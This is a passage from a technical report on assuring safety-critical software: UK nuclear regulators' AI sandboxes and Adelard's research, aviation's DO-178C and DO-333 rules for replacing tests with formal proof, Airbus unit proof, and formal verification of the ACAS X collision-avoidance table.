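Even when all the evidence agrees, the brakes may wear out later. The white paper therefore recommends checking a proof's assumptions while the robot is working. The hypothetical arm could measure its deceleration at every stop and shut itself down if the value fell below 0.4 metres per second squared. This narrows the reality gap, but only for assumptions that someone has written down and fitted a sensor to check.

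### Assuming that the glovebox AI fails

In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency, which also regulates nuclear sites, ran what they described as the world's first nuclear "regulatory sandbox", in which regulators and companies work through a proposed technology together before anyone asks for permission to use it. Adelard wrote parts of a mock safety case for the participants to criticise. ONR and the Environment Agency named their report, *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, after the fund that paid for the exercise. It describes two trial applications of AI, one to help find defects in plant components and the other to control a robot in a glovebox.

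The participants considered two ways to run the glovebox. A person could operate the arms from a distance while the AI applied resistance through the controls to prevent collisions. Alternatively, the AI could carry out whole tasks while a person supervised remotely. In both cases the main hazards were harm to the operator and a leak, which would also create a large amount of radioactive waste.

The first question they examined in depth was whether a safety case could include a failure probability for the AI. They thought this was not currently possible, and noted that earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, a standard grade of reliability, had also failed. They also feared that assigning a probability could encourage the wrong behaviour. They considered rigorous testing likely to be essential, but thought it might not be enough to support a reliability claim for such a complex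 system.

Their answer was that where a failure could have significant consequences, the safety analysis should set the AI's probability of failure to 1. This is a planning assumption, not an estimate of how often the AI would fail. It means the safety case has to rely entirely on other equipment.

Suppose that a robot does one job a year, and that an AI failure would drive its arm into the wall. The designers want no more than one breach in 10,000 years. If they could show that the AI fails in no more than one job in 100, they could accept a wall that breaks in one impact in 100, as long as the two failures are independent. If they instead assume that the AI fails on every job, they need a wall that breaks in no more than one impact in 10,000.

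The participants similarly concluded that the key design change needed to justify autonomous operation was to replace the glovebox with a containment that could withstand any force they could postulate from a fault in the arm. They also discussed weakening the arm or arranging the equipment so that the arm could not strike the containment.

This replaces a question about AI with one about the strength of a structure. Engineers can calculate the greatest force the motors can produce and test the wall against it, as with the containment building in Asmis's comparison. But a strong wall does not stop the arm from dropping a container or mixing up two kinds of waste inside the cell. The participants also thought some of the safeguards they discussed could be hard to add to existing plants.

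The ONR and Environment Agency report gives no role to formal proof, but one of the participants' suggestions could use it. They proposed that systems without AI should confirm the arm's movements one at a time, much as the white paper's governor would. Setting the AI's failure probability to 1 does not determine how reliable such a checker is. A developer could specify and verify the checker as ordinary software, then ask the regulator to count it towards the system's safety.

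The participants wanted the AI locked before use and any changes formally controlled. They thought a system that kept learning could serve as an aid with no safety role, but that an operator probably couldn't justify it for safe operation. Such a system might also be hard to reconcile with current guidance on two nuclear site licence conditions, which govern plant modifications and operating instructions. Some tests that a supplier would normally run in the factory might have to be run on site, because lighting or temperature could change how the AI behaves.

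The ONR and the Environment Agency state that the sandbox findings are not formal regulatory positions. The group was also exploring designs on paper, so it had no robot whose failures it could count.

### Three regulators look to the surrounding system

A year later, ONR agreed a set of principles with the US NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the successor to the board that licensed Darlington. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out these principles, which are neither requirements nor guidance. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others need not.

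The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. The hardest cases are those where a failure would be serious and the AI has high autonomy, because nobody may have time to check an output before the system acts on it. An AI that helps to design a safety system could do just as much damage, but engineers can examine the design before they build it. This use is therefore a better candidate for verification, even if nobody can verify the AI itself.

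Like the sandbox participants, the regulators knew of no method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. They were more pessimistic about testing, and thought that most AI systems would be too complex for testing alone to provide any significant assurance of safety. An operator might therefore have to get the necessary reliability from the architecture, meaning the way the AI connects to everything else. For instance, if conventional equipment restricts the AI to safe outputs, the operator can rely on that equipment.

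The AI can still affect safety indirectly. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then has more unnecessary trips, each of which can lead to a reactor shutdown. If the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands, an increase from one demand a year to four would quadruple the expected rate of failures. A proof about the shutdown software would not reveal this, because the shutdown system has not changed; the plant needs it more often.

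The regulators also used a glovebox as an example, and put more weight on the benefits than the sandbox participants had. They suggested that the risk of an AI damaging the containment might be negligible compared with the benefit of keeping workers away from radiation. This fits British law, which requires operators to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. A robot that sometimes fails can meet that requirement if the remaining risk is tolerable and the alternative would put people in more danger.

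CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that engineers may eventually develop techniques to verify that AI is reliable enough for uses where failure has serious consequences, but that these techniques would first have to be clearly demonstrated. They did not name formal methods.

### What an analyst can prove about a trained network

ONR had meanwhile turned to Adelard for more detailed research. Adelard's 2021 review had found that ONR's high-level safety principles were strong, but that the guidance beneath them needed interpretation before anyone could apply it to machine learning. Two further reports followed in 2026. The first, Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, examined why the usual evidence works badly for AI.

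An operator may ask for a system that recognises people in images, but nobody can write a specification that gives the right answer for every possible image. If somebody could, a programmer could turn it into ordinary software and there would be little need for AI. In practice the training data serves as the specification, and it may not match what the designers meant. A theorem prover can't show that the network recognises people correctly, because there is no precise definition of "a person" to check it against.

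Adelard then applied the two-legged approach, under which ONR expects evidence of excellent production as well as independent checks. Production standards for AI are still new, and Adelard doubted that following them would help as much as following standards does for conventional software. A developer of conventional software can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it and look for mistakes there, but nobody can do this with the millions of numerical weights in a large neural network.

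The independent checks have a similar problem. Adelard notes that static analysis can rule out run-time errors, such as division by zero, in the code that implements the AI algorithm. But the same code runs whether the weights are good or bad, so the proof would hold even if the network failed to detect people. Adelard found that trained networks are often so complex that the only option is to test them from the outside.

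Luckcuck and colleagues had been more hopeful. In their white paper, they ask developers to show that the network gives the same classification to two inputs that look identical to a person, and they say developers can check this formally or by testing. The two views are compatible if each claim stays narrow. An analyst may be able to prove that no tiny change to a particular photograph would make the network overlook a hand. That proof covers a vast number of slightly altered images, but it does not cover photographs that nobody selected for analysis or show that the network classified the original photograph correctly.

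The difficulty that led Asmis to distrust testing at Darlington is worse for neural networks, because their output can change abruptly between similar inputs. Retraining a network to fix a fault can also alter its behaviour on unrelated inputs, so developers have to repeat the tests. Adelard concluded that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software.

According to Adelard, an operator could still try to justify using an AI component by arguing that any output it produces is tolerable, that other components will prevent a bad output from causing harm, or that the AI removes a greater risk than it introduces.

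The first argument leaves the most room for proof, although Adelard does not present it in those terms. Suppose an AI adjusts a valve, and a few lines of conventional code cap the setting at 40%. An analyst could prove that no command exceeds the cap, as in the proof about the arm's speed. Engineers would then have to show that the plant is safe at every setting up to 40%. If the AI controlled several valves, they would have to show this for every combination of settings.

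That would establish safety but not usefulness. As Adelard points out, a random number generator behind the same limits would be equally safe. The operator must also show that the AI does better than a conventional controller, and a proof about the limits does not help show that.

The second argument relies on monitors. A simple monitor that could work out the right answer in every case would make the AI unnecessary, so the monitor usually has to check something more limited, such as whether the AI is working in the conditions it was designed for, whether its internal state suggests uncertainty, or whether its output stays within known safe limits. Even the first check can be difficult. For example, a designer can easily require good lighting, but it is much harder to write a program that decides whether a particular image meets that requirement.

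A robot that plans long sequences of actions is even harder to monitor. Each step may look harmless, and nobody can list all the possible sequences in advance, so a monitor may detect the danger only once the robot has reached an unsafe state. Adelard thought full autonomy would probably have to wait for better assurance methods, except where the robot has no safety role or something outside it, such as a sealed enclosure, limits what it can do.

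The second report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), recommends starting with systems that have little effect on safety, such as tools that predict when equipment will need maintenance. Operators would then move on to AI that conventional equipment can keep within safe limits, and only later to more critical uses. The consultants judged that the industry was still early in the first of three research phases, the last of which could take up to ten years.

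The route map could eventually change how ONR treats proof. It calls for research into the limits of testing AI and into other ways of providing assurance, and suggests that ONR consider "property-based approaches" in place of the two legs. An operator would then argue directly that the system has particular properties, rather than that its developers and checkers did good work. A formal proof suits such an argument because it always concerns a stated property. But the route map is a consultancy's research proposal, and ONR's decision to publish it does not make it policy.

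The agreement between the sandbox and the research is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because Adelard helped to run the 2023 exercise, wrote both sets of research reports and drew on the three regulators' principles in its later work. Specialists in formal methods might have given more attention to what they could prove about the governors and monitors, as the university researchers who wrote the white paper did.

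### Weld X-rays and waste sorting

ONR ran a second sandbox between September 2025 and March 2026, with more detailed proposals from industry than in the first. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two uses of AI, one for inspecting welds and one for handling waste. Both involved networks that are trained on labelled examples, perform a single task and do not change afterwards. These restrictions make the networks much easier to assess than the autonomous glovebox.

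In the first use, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C want AI to examine X-ray images of welds. A human radiographer would review only a sample of its decisions. The target is the current industry standard of detecting at least 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence.

Testing can support this number. By the formula for failure-free trials, a system that found 29 defects out of 29 would meet the target. If it missed one, the developers would need to test it on 46 defects in total. The weld target takes far fewer trials than the roughly 10,000 simulated accidents in the Darlington tests because it allows the AI to miss one defect in ten. If the radiographer's sample is small, a later safeguard would have to catch most of the defects the AI misses.

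Even 29 suitable defects may be hard to find, because good manufacturing leaves few of them. The developers may have to use artificial images or images from other applications, and the calculation is valid only if those images resemble the defects the AI will inspect in service. They also trained and tested their models without any images of normal welds, so the tests cannot show how often the AI would reject a sound weld and cause unnecessary repairs.

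The waste projects come from Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which are cleaning up old nuclear sites. In one, AI would analyse video of radioactive sludge as it drops, estimate how runny it is and advise an operator how far to fill a container. The preliminary target is a correct estimate for at least two in every three drops. That accuracy would be very poor for a shutdown system, but in this project a qualified person makes the final decision.

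In the other project, AI would pick out particular items from mixed waste, and a conventional gamma detector would then check how radioactive they are. The AI currently detects about 80% of these items. The manual process it would replace has sent no waste to the wrong place, and the developers want to keep that record while working faster. The detector can catch items the AI picks out wrongly, but items the AI misses may never reach the detector, so the operator would need another safeguard for the remaining 20%.

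The industry is interested in these systems because they could save money. ONR quotes estimated savings of £100 million to £500 million for the sludge system and more than £400 million for automated sorting across the UK's old nuclear sites.

The regulators found no fundamental reason why either use would conflict with existing rules. They asked for suitable data, robust testing and verification evidence, good tools and continued monitoring after deployment, but did not list formal proof. That omission is reasonable for image recognition, where nobody can specify the right answer precisely, but they also did not specify how an operator should verify the conventional equipment that limits the AI.

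ONR's view has become slightly more positive. Commenting on the 2026 research, ONR wrote that researchers had not yet found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. But it saw signs that operators might be able to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications if the whole system is suitably designed.

The second sandbox did not produce a formal regulatory position either. An operator that wants to use one of these systems must still submit its own case, which a separate team of regulators will assess.

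## Aircraft software rules that let proof replace some tests

British nuclear regulators leave each operator to argue how much a proof should count, but aviation has written guidance on when a proof can replace a test and what else the applicant must then supply. The guidance is DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the aircraft software guidelines DO-178C. RTCA, a US standards body, produced both documents with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, and American and European regulators accept them as a means of compliance. Before 2011, Airbus had already replaced some tests with proofs on the A380, under older guidelines that did not set out when a proof could replace a test.

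### More objectives for more dangerous software

Under DO-178C, the applicant works out how a malfunction in a piece of software could affect the aircraft, and the worst outcome determines the software's level, from A to E. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements. The standard sets no failure rate for software to meet. Rushby counts the objectives in the previous edition, DO-178B, which used the same levels.

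| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: greatly reduces safety margins or overloads the crew | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | – | 28 |
| E | None | – | 0 |

The tolerable failure rate is 100 times lower for Level A than for Level B, but Level A adds only one objective. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because the objectives all concern correctness and it isn't obvious why meeting more of them should make failures rarer. His answer, described in the first section, is that more scrutiny makes the software more likely to be free of faults that matter. The guidelines do not include this argument.

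Developers write the requirements in two layers. High-level requirements describe what the software must do as a whole, and low-level requirements describe each part in enough detail for a programmer to write the code. Traditionally, testers run the finished program against both layers. This is expensive. In *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013), Moy and Ledinot report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

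A small invented function shows what the tests look like. It protects an aircraft's flaps, the wing surfaces that extend for take-off and landing and that high speed can damage. The function receives the airspeed and the pilot's selected flap setting, from 0 to 4. At 250 knots or less, it must return the pilot's selection. Above 250 knots, it must return the selection or 1, whichever is smaller. The programmer writes: if the speed is above 250 and the selection is above 1, return 1; otherwise return the selection.

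Testers then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests have exercised. Level A requires a demanding form called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The flap function has one decision with two conditions, so three tests are enough:

| Airspeed | Selected | Required output |
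|---|---|---|
| 300 knots | 3 | 1 |
| 200 knots | 3 | 3 |
| 300 knots | 1 | 1 |

If the programmer had typed 260 instead of 250, the function would still pass all three tests with full coverage. A careful tester would also try 251 knots and catch the mistake. But coverage only measures which code has run, and the tester chooses the test values.

### What DO-333 requires in place of a test

A proof covers every airspeed and would expose the mistyped number. To receive certification credit for one, the applicant has to meet several conditions.

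The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, so that each requirement has only one interpretation. The method must also be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. It may fail to prove a true property, which takes up an engineer's time but does not put a faulty program on an aircraft. The soundness requirement rules out static analysis tools that miss real faults.

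If a tool does the analysis, the applicant must qualify it, which means showing that it can be trusted for that job. In *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009), Airbus engineers describe what this involved under DO-178B. The applicant runs the tool on representative cases and checks that it gives the expected results, so confidence in the proofs rests partly on testing the tool.

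The applicant must also show that the properties proved for the source code still hold for the compiled program. Nuclear Electric took on the same task at Sizewell B. Moy and Ledinot describe ways to make this easier, such as banning language features that are hard to trace and choosing compiler settings that preserve the program's structure.

Coverage is harder to replace because, as Rushby points out, MC/DC does more than make testing thorough. Testers derive their cases from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are very detailed. Any code that no test reaches may be there by mistake. An applicant who simply swapped the tests for proofs could lose these checks on the requirements and the code, so DO-333 sets out four activities to replace them.

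The applicant must show that each requirement has a proof and must justify every assumption behind that proof. For example, a proof about the flaps might assume an airspeed between 0 and 500 knots. If the airspeed sensor sends −1 to signal a fault, the proof does not cover that case.

Next, the applicant must show that the requirements are complete, with a specified output for every input. A tool can check that the cases leave no gaps and do not overlap. For instance, it could detect a missing rule for how the flap function handles a reading of −1. But if the limit should also have depended on altitude, the tool would not detect the error, because the requirements don't mention altitude.

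The third activity is to look for unintended data flows. The function's output should depend only on the airspeed and the pilot's selection, and a tool can detect whether it also depends on the position of the landing gear.

Finally, even when a program has a complete set of proofs, a person must check it for code that corresponds to no requirement, including code that can never run. DO-333 specifies "review or analysis (other than formal)" for this. Moy and Ledinot explain that no practical tool can find all such code without producing too many false alarms to be useful.

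### Why tests on the real computer remain

Souyris and colleagues expected that DO-178 would always require engineers to run the real program on the real hardware to check that the two work together, which is only an assumption in a proof about source code. They also gave a practical reason not to cut testing too far. Manufacturers often develop flight-control computers almost from scratch for a new aircraft, so the software tests also help engineers find hardware defects, which they would find later with too few tests.

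Tests also cover faults in how functions work together. Airbus proves each function separately, using a stand-in for any other function it calls. If one function returns an altitude in feet and another reads it as metres, both could satisfy their own requirements and the program would still be wrong. Airbus was researching proofs that covered groups of functions, but in 2009 Souyris and colleagues knew of no cost-effective way to prove that a whole aircraft program met its specific requirements.

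Other formal tools could analyse a whole program, but only for general properties. Astrée, which uses abstract interpretation, could check 500,000 lines of code for errors such as division by zero. It raised almost no false alarms on the type of program its designers had tuned it for, but it could not determine whether the flap limit should be 250 knots or 260.

### Unit proof on the A380

Airbus's work began with trials of Caveat, a tool for analysing programs written in C, described in *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, 1999). Airbus began transferring formal tools to its software teams in 2001 and has used Caveat in development since 2002. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes how proof replaced unit testing, the testing of each function on its own, for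 a critical A380 application. Only the design phase and the unit checks changed in the development process. According to *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, Airbus used Caveat on significant portions of the A380's Flight Control and Guidance Unit.

During detailed design, an engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract in first-order logic, with a precondition on the function's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. A programmer then writes the C code. The Caveat tool extracts the code's data and control flows, and the engineer compares them with the design. Caveat then tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract.

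The proof works backwards from the postcondition. Part of the flap function's postcondition is that the output is at most 1 whenever the speed is above 250 knots. If the function returns 1, the condition holds. If it returns the pilot's selection, then either the speed was 250 or less or the selection was already 1 or less, so the condition still holds. If the programmer had typed 260 instead of 250, the function could return a selected setting of 3 at 255 knots, and the proof would fail.

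Airbus worked with the certification authorities to get unit proof authorised as an alternative method of compliance with DO-178B. The authorities mainly needed to know whether the proved properties together described everything the code could do, because a proof is exhaustive only for the property it concerns. Souyris and colleagues report that Airbus combined formal proof with human review to argue that the properties did so. The company also qualified Caveat as a verification tool and analysed the compiler's output.

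The A380 received its type certificate, the binding approval of its design, in December 2006. The certificate covered the whole aircraft, but the authorities' agreement on unit proof applied only to particular software in that project. An applicant without Airbus's experience would have had to make its own case for unit proof. DO-333 turned the approach into general guidance, and Airbus later used unit proof on the A350 airliner and the A400M military transport.

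The reported savings are less well documented than the method. Moy and Ledinot state that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even after the extra work on compiled code, mainly because it made maintenance easier. Once engineers have written a contract, the tool can automatically check a revised function against it. But they give no figure for Airbus, and one of their co-authors, Hervé Delseny, was an Airbus engineer. He also belonged to the group that drafted DO-333, according to a membership list in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011).

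The business-jet maker Dassault-Aviation experimented with proof on flight-control programs of about 50,000 lines, to show that a few hundred assertions about the software would hold even with abnormal inputs. Checking this by hand took about a person-month for every release. The formal analysis took about a person-month to set up and could then be rerun with little extra work, so it saved nothing on the first release and roughly a person-month on each later one, until a major change to the algorithms required experts to revise the set-up. Dassault had never checked these assertions by testing, so the savings are relative to manual analysis.

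Matra Transport had dropped unit tests even earlier, for the safety software of the Paris Métro's driverless line 14, which opened in 1998. It still tested the complete system. Matra developed the software using the B method, in which engineers start with an abstract model that states the safety properties and add detail in steps, proving each time that the new version still satisfies the previous one. A tool then translates the most detailed model into program code. Airbus's programmers, by contrast, write the code themselves and prove it afterwards. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, 2024) counts railways among the well-known successes of formal methods.

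### What a certifier would see

Under DO-178C, the applicant first writes a plan that lists which objectives from DO-178C and DO-333 apply to each software component and explains how the work will meet them. A certifier can therefore object to a proposed proof before anyone has spent months on it.

In 2012 NASA commissioned research from Boeing and Rockwell Collins because it expected developers to need more help than DO-333 alone provided. The resulting report, by Cofer and Miller, uses the example of a two-channel flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's actual flight path with the intended one and calculates commands to correct the difference. The report concentrates on the evidence for DO-178C's verification objectives.

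The properties in the following table are invented, but they show the kind of evidence that each of the report's three methods produces.

| Method | Example of a property | What the certifier receives | What the certifier must still question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | The two channels are never both in command | Definitions, a theorem and a proof that a computer can recheck | Whether the definitions match the design |
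| Model checking | Pressing "go around" always cancels the landing mode | A result for each property, with a counterexample if it fails | Whether the model matches the software |
| Abstract interpretation | The code never divides by zero | A list of warnings, with a reason for dismissing each false one | Whether those reasons are correct |

The case studies give applicants and certifiers a common example to work from, but Cofer and Miller did not intend them to represent a complete certification effort. The A380 is much stronger evidence of what an authority will accept.

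### Why most developers still test

Most developers of aircraft software still rely mainly on tests. In *FM@Collins*, presented at a workshop, Cofer (2019) considered what formal methods could do for Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins. Cofer answered "maybe" to whether they could satisfy certification objectives and "some, but not all" to whether they could eliminate testing.

A company that adopts unit proof still needs a test laboratory, test engineers and a programme of tests on the real hardware. Proof reduces the cost of testing but adds the cost of contracts, tools and training. Dassault's figures suggest that a company that releases many versions of the same software can recover the added cost, but one that rarely changes its software may not.

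Developers are also under little regulatory pressure to change. The FAA lets companies keep using their DO-178B processes for new software if those processes have worked well and have no known deficiencies. If the processes include formal methods, the FAA must already have accepted them on an earlier certified project. A company that only tests may therefore be able to stay with DO-178B, but it has to move to DO-178C if it wants to start using proof.

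Tool qualification is a further obstacle. NASA's *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* examined the barriers to qualifying existing formal tools and proposed remedies. The project simulated the qualification of two tools, the model checker Java PathFinder and the abstract interpretation engine CodeHawk. NASA published the results to help applicants and authorities, but a simulated qualification doesn't earn certification credit on a real aircraft.

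The objection about scarce expertise is weaker than it was. Dassault needed a specialist to set up the analysis, but the ordinary verification team could then rerun it. A later project with Airbus aimed to raise the proportion of proofs that a tool completes automatically from 80% to 99% (Correnson and Souyris, 2017, slides titled *From 80% to 99%*). With 1,000 properties to prove, that would reduce the number left for people from 200 to 10. The AI systems described in the first section could take over more of this work, and a qualified checker can confirm a proof no matter who or what found it. Luckcuck and Farrell, researchers in formal methods, complain that people still discourage the use of these methods with arguments that papers from 1990 and 1995 had already described as myths. But they accept that formal verification takes time, skill and a clear specification.

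Errors in the requirements are a more serious problem. Moy and Ledinot agree with Rushby that such errors are more common in practice than coding errors. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to readings from a single faulty sensor. The software behaved as its designers had specified, so a proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

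Unit tests are no better than formal proof at catching wrong requirements. Testers derive the tests from the same low-level requirements, so a wrong requirement produces a wrong expected result and the faulty program passes. Writing requirements in a formal notation at least removes ambiguity and lets a tool look for contradictions. Neither method can show that the requirements would keep the aircraft safe. For that, the manufacturer depends on the safety analysis of the whole aircraft, and on simulator and flight tests in which a pilot might notice the software doing the wrong thing.

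### Current status in the United States and Europe

The FAA recognises DO-178C and DO-333 in an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The circular is guidance, not a regulation, but an applicant who uses it must follow it in all applicable respects and can't use DO-333 without DO-178C. For some drones, the FAA has accepted flight tests in place of this kind of software evidence.

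The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives closely matching guidance in *AMC 20-115D* (2017), which calls the two documents by their European names, ED-12C and ED-216. An applicant may propose an alternative, but it must provide an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it for each product. Neither document was written for trained neural networks, which EASA is addressing in separate guidance.

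Both documents remain current in December 2026. The FAA (2026) plans a new version of its circular in connection with a supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software, still in preparation. EUROCAE's *WG-117* page describes the work programme of the group responsible for these standards, which includes no revision of DO-178C or DO-333. The programme does include a revision of the companion document on tool qualification, targeted for June 2029. That revision could change what developers must do before a regulator will rely on their proof tools.

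## Collision-avoidance rules for drones: ACAS X and DAIDALUS

The most important requirement for collision-avoidance software is its algorithm, the rule for when to tell a pilot to climb, descend or turn. If the rule is faulty, the equipment will be faulty even if the manufacturer codes the rule correctly. Researchers applied formal proof to two of these algorithms while US agencies were still developing them. The FAA's ACAS X, which has versions for airliners and for drones, gives last-minute instructions to avoid a collision. NASA's DAIDALUS advises a drone's remote pilot earlier, to keep the drone far enough from other aircraft that it should not need such instructions.

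### How ACAS X decides what to advise

Large passenger aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which the FAA began developing in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. Its designers based its rules on the geometry of flight paths. For ACAS X, a computer works out the best advice in advance for hundreds of billions of situations and stores the results in a table, which the equipment consults in flight. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes the table and the method used to check it.

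The ACAS X calculation starts from a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might climb, descend or turn, with and without an advisory. It assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It also assigns a small penalty to each advisory, because pilots will not accept a system that keeps interrupting them. For each situation, the computer finds the action with the lowest expected penalty over all the ways the encounter could continue.

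Suppose, using invented numbers, that the penalties are 10,000 for a near collision and 10 for an advisory. Without an advisory, the chance of a near collision is one in 500, and an advisory to climb reduces it to one in 5,000. The expected penalty is 20 without the advisory and 12 with it (2 for the remaining risk plus 10 for the interruption), so ACAS X issues the advisory. If the chance without an advisory were only one in 2,000, the expected penalty would be 5, less than the 10 for an advisory, so ACAS X would wait and reassess a second later.

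ACAS X's table is designed to allow a small risk in some situations, which makes it hard to say what a proof of its safety should establish. Nobody could prove that ACAS X prevents every near collision anyway, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help.

### Proving where an instruction is safe

The table was too large to reason about directly, so Jeannin and colleagues worked out, independently of it, the positions and speeds from which a particular advisory prevents a near collision if the pilot follows it. They called these the advisory's safe region.

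For example, suppose an aircraft is flying level towards another at the same height, and its pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared. Once the aircraft has reached the required rate, its height gain after t seconds is at least

h = 25t − 25²/(2 × 8) = 25t − 39 feet.

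The aircraft gains the necessary 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If the two aircraft are closing at 800 feet per second, the instruction is safe when they are at least about 5,000 feet apart, including the 500-foot horizontal margin. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the distance rises to about 9,000 feet. The proof is stricter than this, because it also covers cases where the pilot accelerates the wrong way during the delay.

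The researchers modeled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions, such as issuing an advisory, with continuous motion governed by differential equations. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to show that no near collision can occur as long as every advisory is safe for the situation in which ACAS X issues it. The theorem holds for any number of advisories and for every way of flying that complies with them, such as climbing faster than instructed.

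The researchers wrote each safe region in two forms. One refers to every future moment of the flight, which made safety easier to prove. The other consists of inequalities that a computer can check quickly for a given position and speed. They proved that the two forms were equivalent, so a simple calculation could replace simulating infinitely many flights. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this theorem as a case study in carrying a safety proof over from one form of a model to another.

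The guarantee assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed and has no collision-avoidance system of its own, that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn, and that ACAS X has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft. It also assumes that the pilot obeys within five seconds, or within three if the advisory strengthens an earlier one. Pilots do not always obey. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

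Jeannin and colleagues defended the straight-line assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, so ACAS X should at least handle that case. Later proofs allowed the other aircraft to manoeuvre.

### Checking 648 billion table entries

The researchers next compared the safe regions with run 13, then the latest version of the airliner table. The table covers 45 relative heights, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 101 distances, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles and 33 states of the previous advisory. The researchers checked the advice for all of the roughly 648.6 billion combinations.

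With a three-second pilot delay, about 15 billion entries, or 2.3% of the total, were counterexamples. In each, the advisory given was outside its safe region although a different one would have been inside its own. The other 97.7% include unsafe situations in which no advisory would have been inside its safe region. The 2.3% gives equal weight to every entry, including combinations of speed and position that aircraft hardly ever reach, so it is not a collision rate.

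In the most troubling counterexamples, the advice created the danger. In one, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and another, 1,200 feet above it, is descending at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, they will pass in about 22 seconds, with the first aircraft about 1,000 feet above the second. But ACAS X tells the first pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off, the other descends to its height, and they pass only 67 feet apart vertically.

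In other cases ACAS X gave no advice when it should have. In one, an aircraft was descending towards another that was 1,000 feet below and 150 feet away horizontally. If the lower pilot climbed for even one second before ACAS X issued an advisory, the strongest available instruction to descend came too late.

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were harmless. When engineers ran some of them through the full system, ACAS X often corrected its first advice in time. The theorem allowed for the possibility that the pilot might follow the first advisory forever, so advice that ACAS X would have changed counted as unsafe. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved a second theorem, under which an advisory counts as safe if a later one can still prevent the near collision. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and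 899 million, depending on how quickly and how strongly the pilot was assumed to react.

One of the remaining cases shows why a later correction is not always possible. Two aircraft are descending, the upper one at 3,000 feet per minute and the lower one at 2,000, with 300 feet between them. ACAS X tells the lower pilot to keep descending. The strongest descent it can order afterwards is 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to stay clear of the upper aircraft. An initial instruction to climb would have worked.

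Even the full comparison left gaps. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between table entries, and a safe answer at every entry does not guarantee a safe one in between. The comparison also left out the in-flight adjustments ACAS X makes for nearby ground or to coordinate with another equipped aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues had proved the safe regions but only sampled the behaviour of ACAS X, and they described the comparison as a thorough test of the table and "not a verification".

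### What the designers changed

According to the 2015 paper, inspection of the table showed that the dangerous "do not climb" case was largely due to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would pass each other, so the developers were improving that part of the system. The counterexamples also became test cases for later versions.

The designers might have corrected the fault even without the proof. In their 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues report that the ACAS X team had independently found very similar behaviour through simulation. There is also no independent count of faults that only the proof revealed, because the published account comes from the researchers who did the work, with FAA funding and in close contact with the developers.

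They also suggested building the safe regions into ACAS X itself. For instance, the optimisation could penalise advice outside those regions, or a run-time monitor could replace such advice in flight. In 2015 they were still discussing this with the developers.

Analysts ran large numbers of simulated encounters, some based on recorded flights, to estimate how much ACAS X reduced near collisions, which the theorem could not show. They divided the number of near collisions with the equipment by the number without it to get a risk ratio. If 1,000 encounters would end in a near collision without ACAS X and 100 still do with it, the ratio is 0.1. The simulated encounters can include turns, sensor errors and slow pilots in realistic proportions, but they may never include an unusual approach in which the advice is dangerous. The check against safe regions covered every table entry, however rare,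 but used a much cruder model of flight.

Overall performance mattered more for acceptance. The FAA's programme office briefed the joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee responsible for the ACAS X standards on the final system's operational validation and performance before the committee completed the 2023 revision, according to its minutes (RTCA, 2023). In the presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems*, FAA official Maggard (2023) justified the move from TCAS to ACAS X by citing ACAS X's better risk ratio and fewer unnecessary alerts.

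### Defining "well clear"

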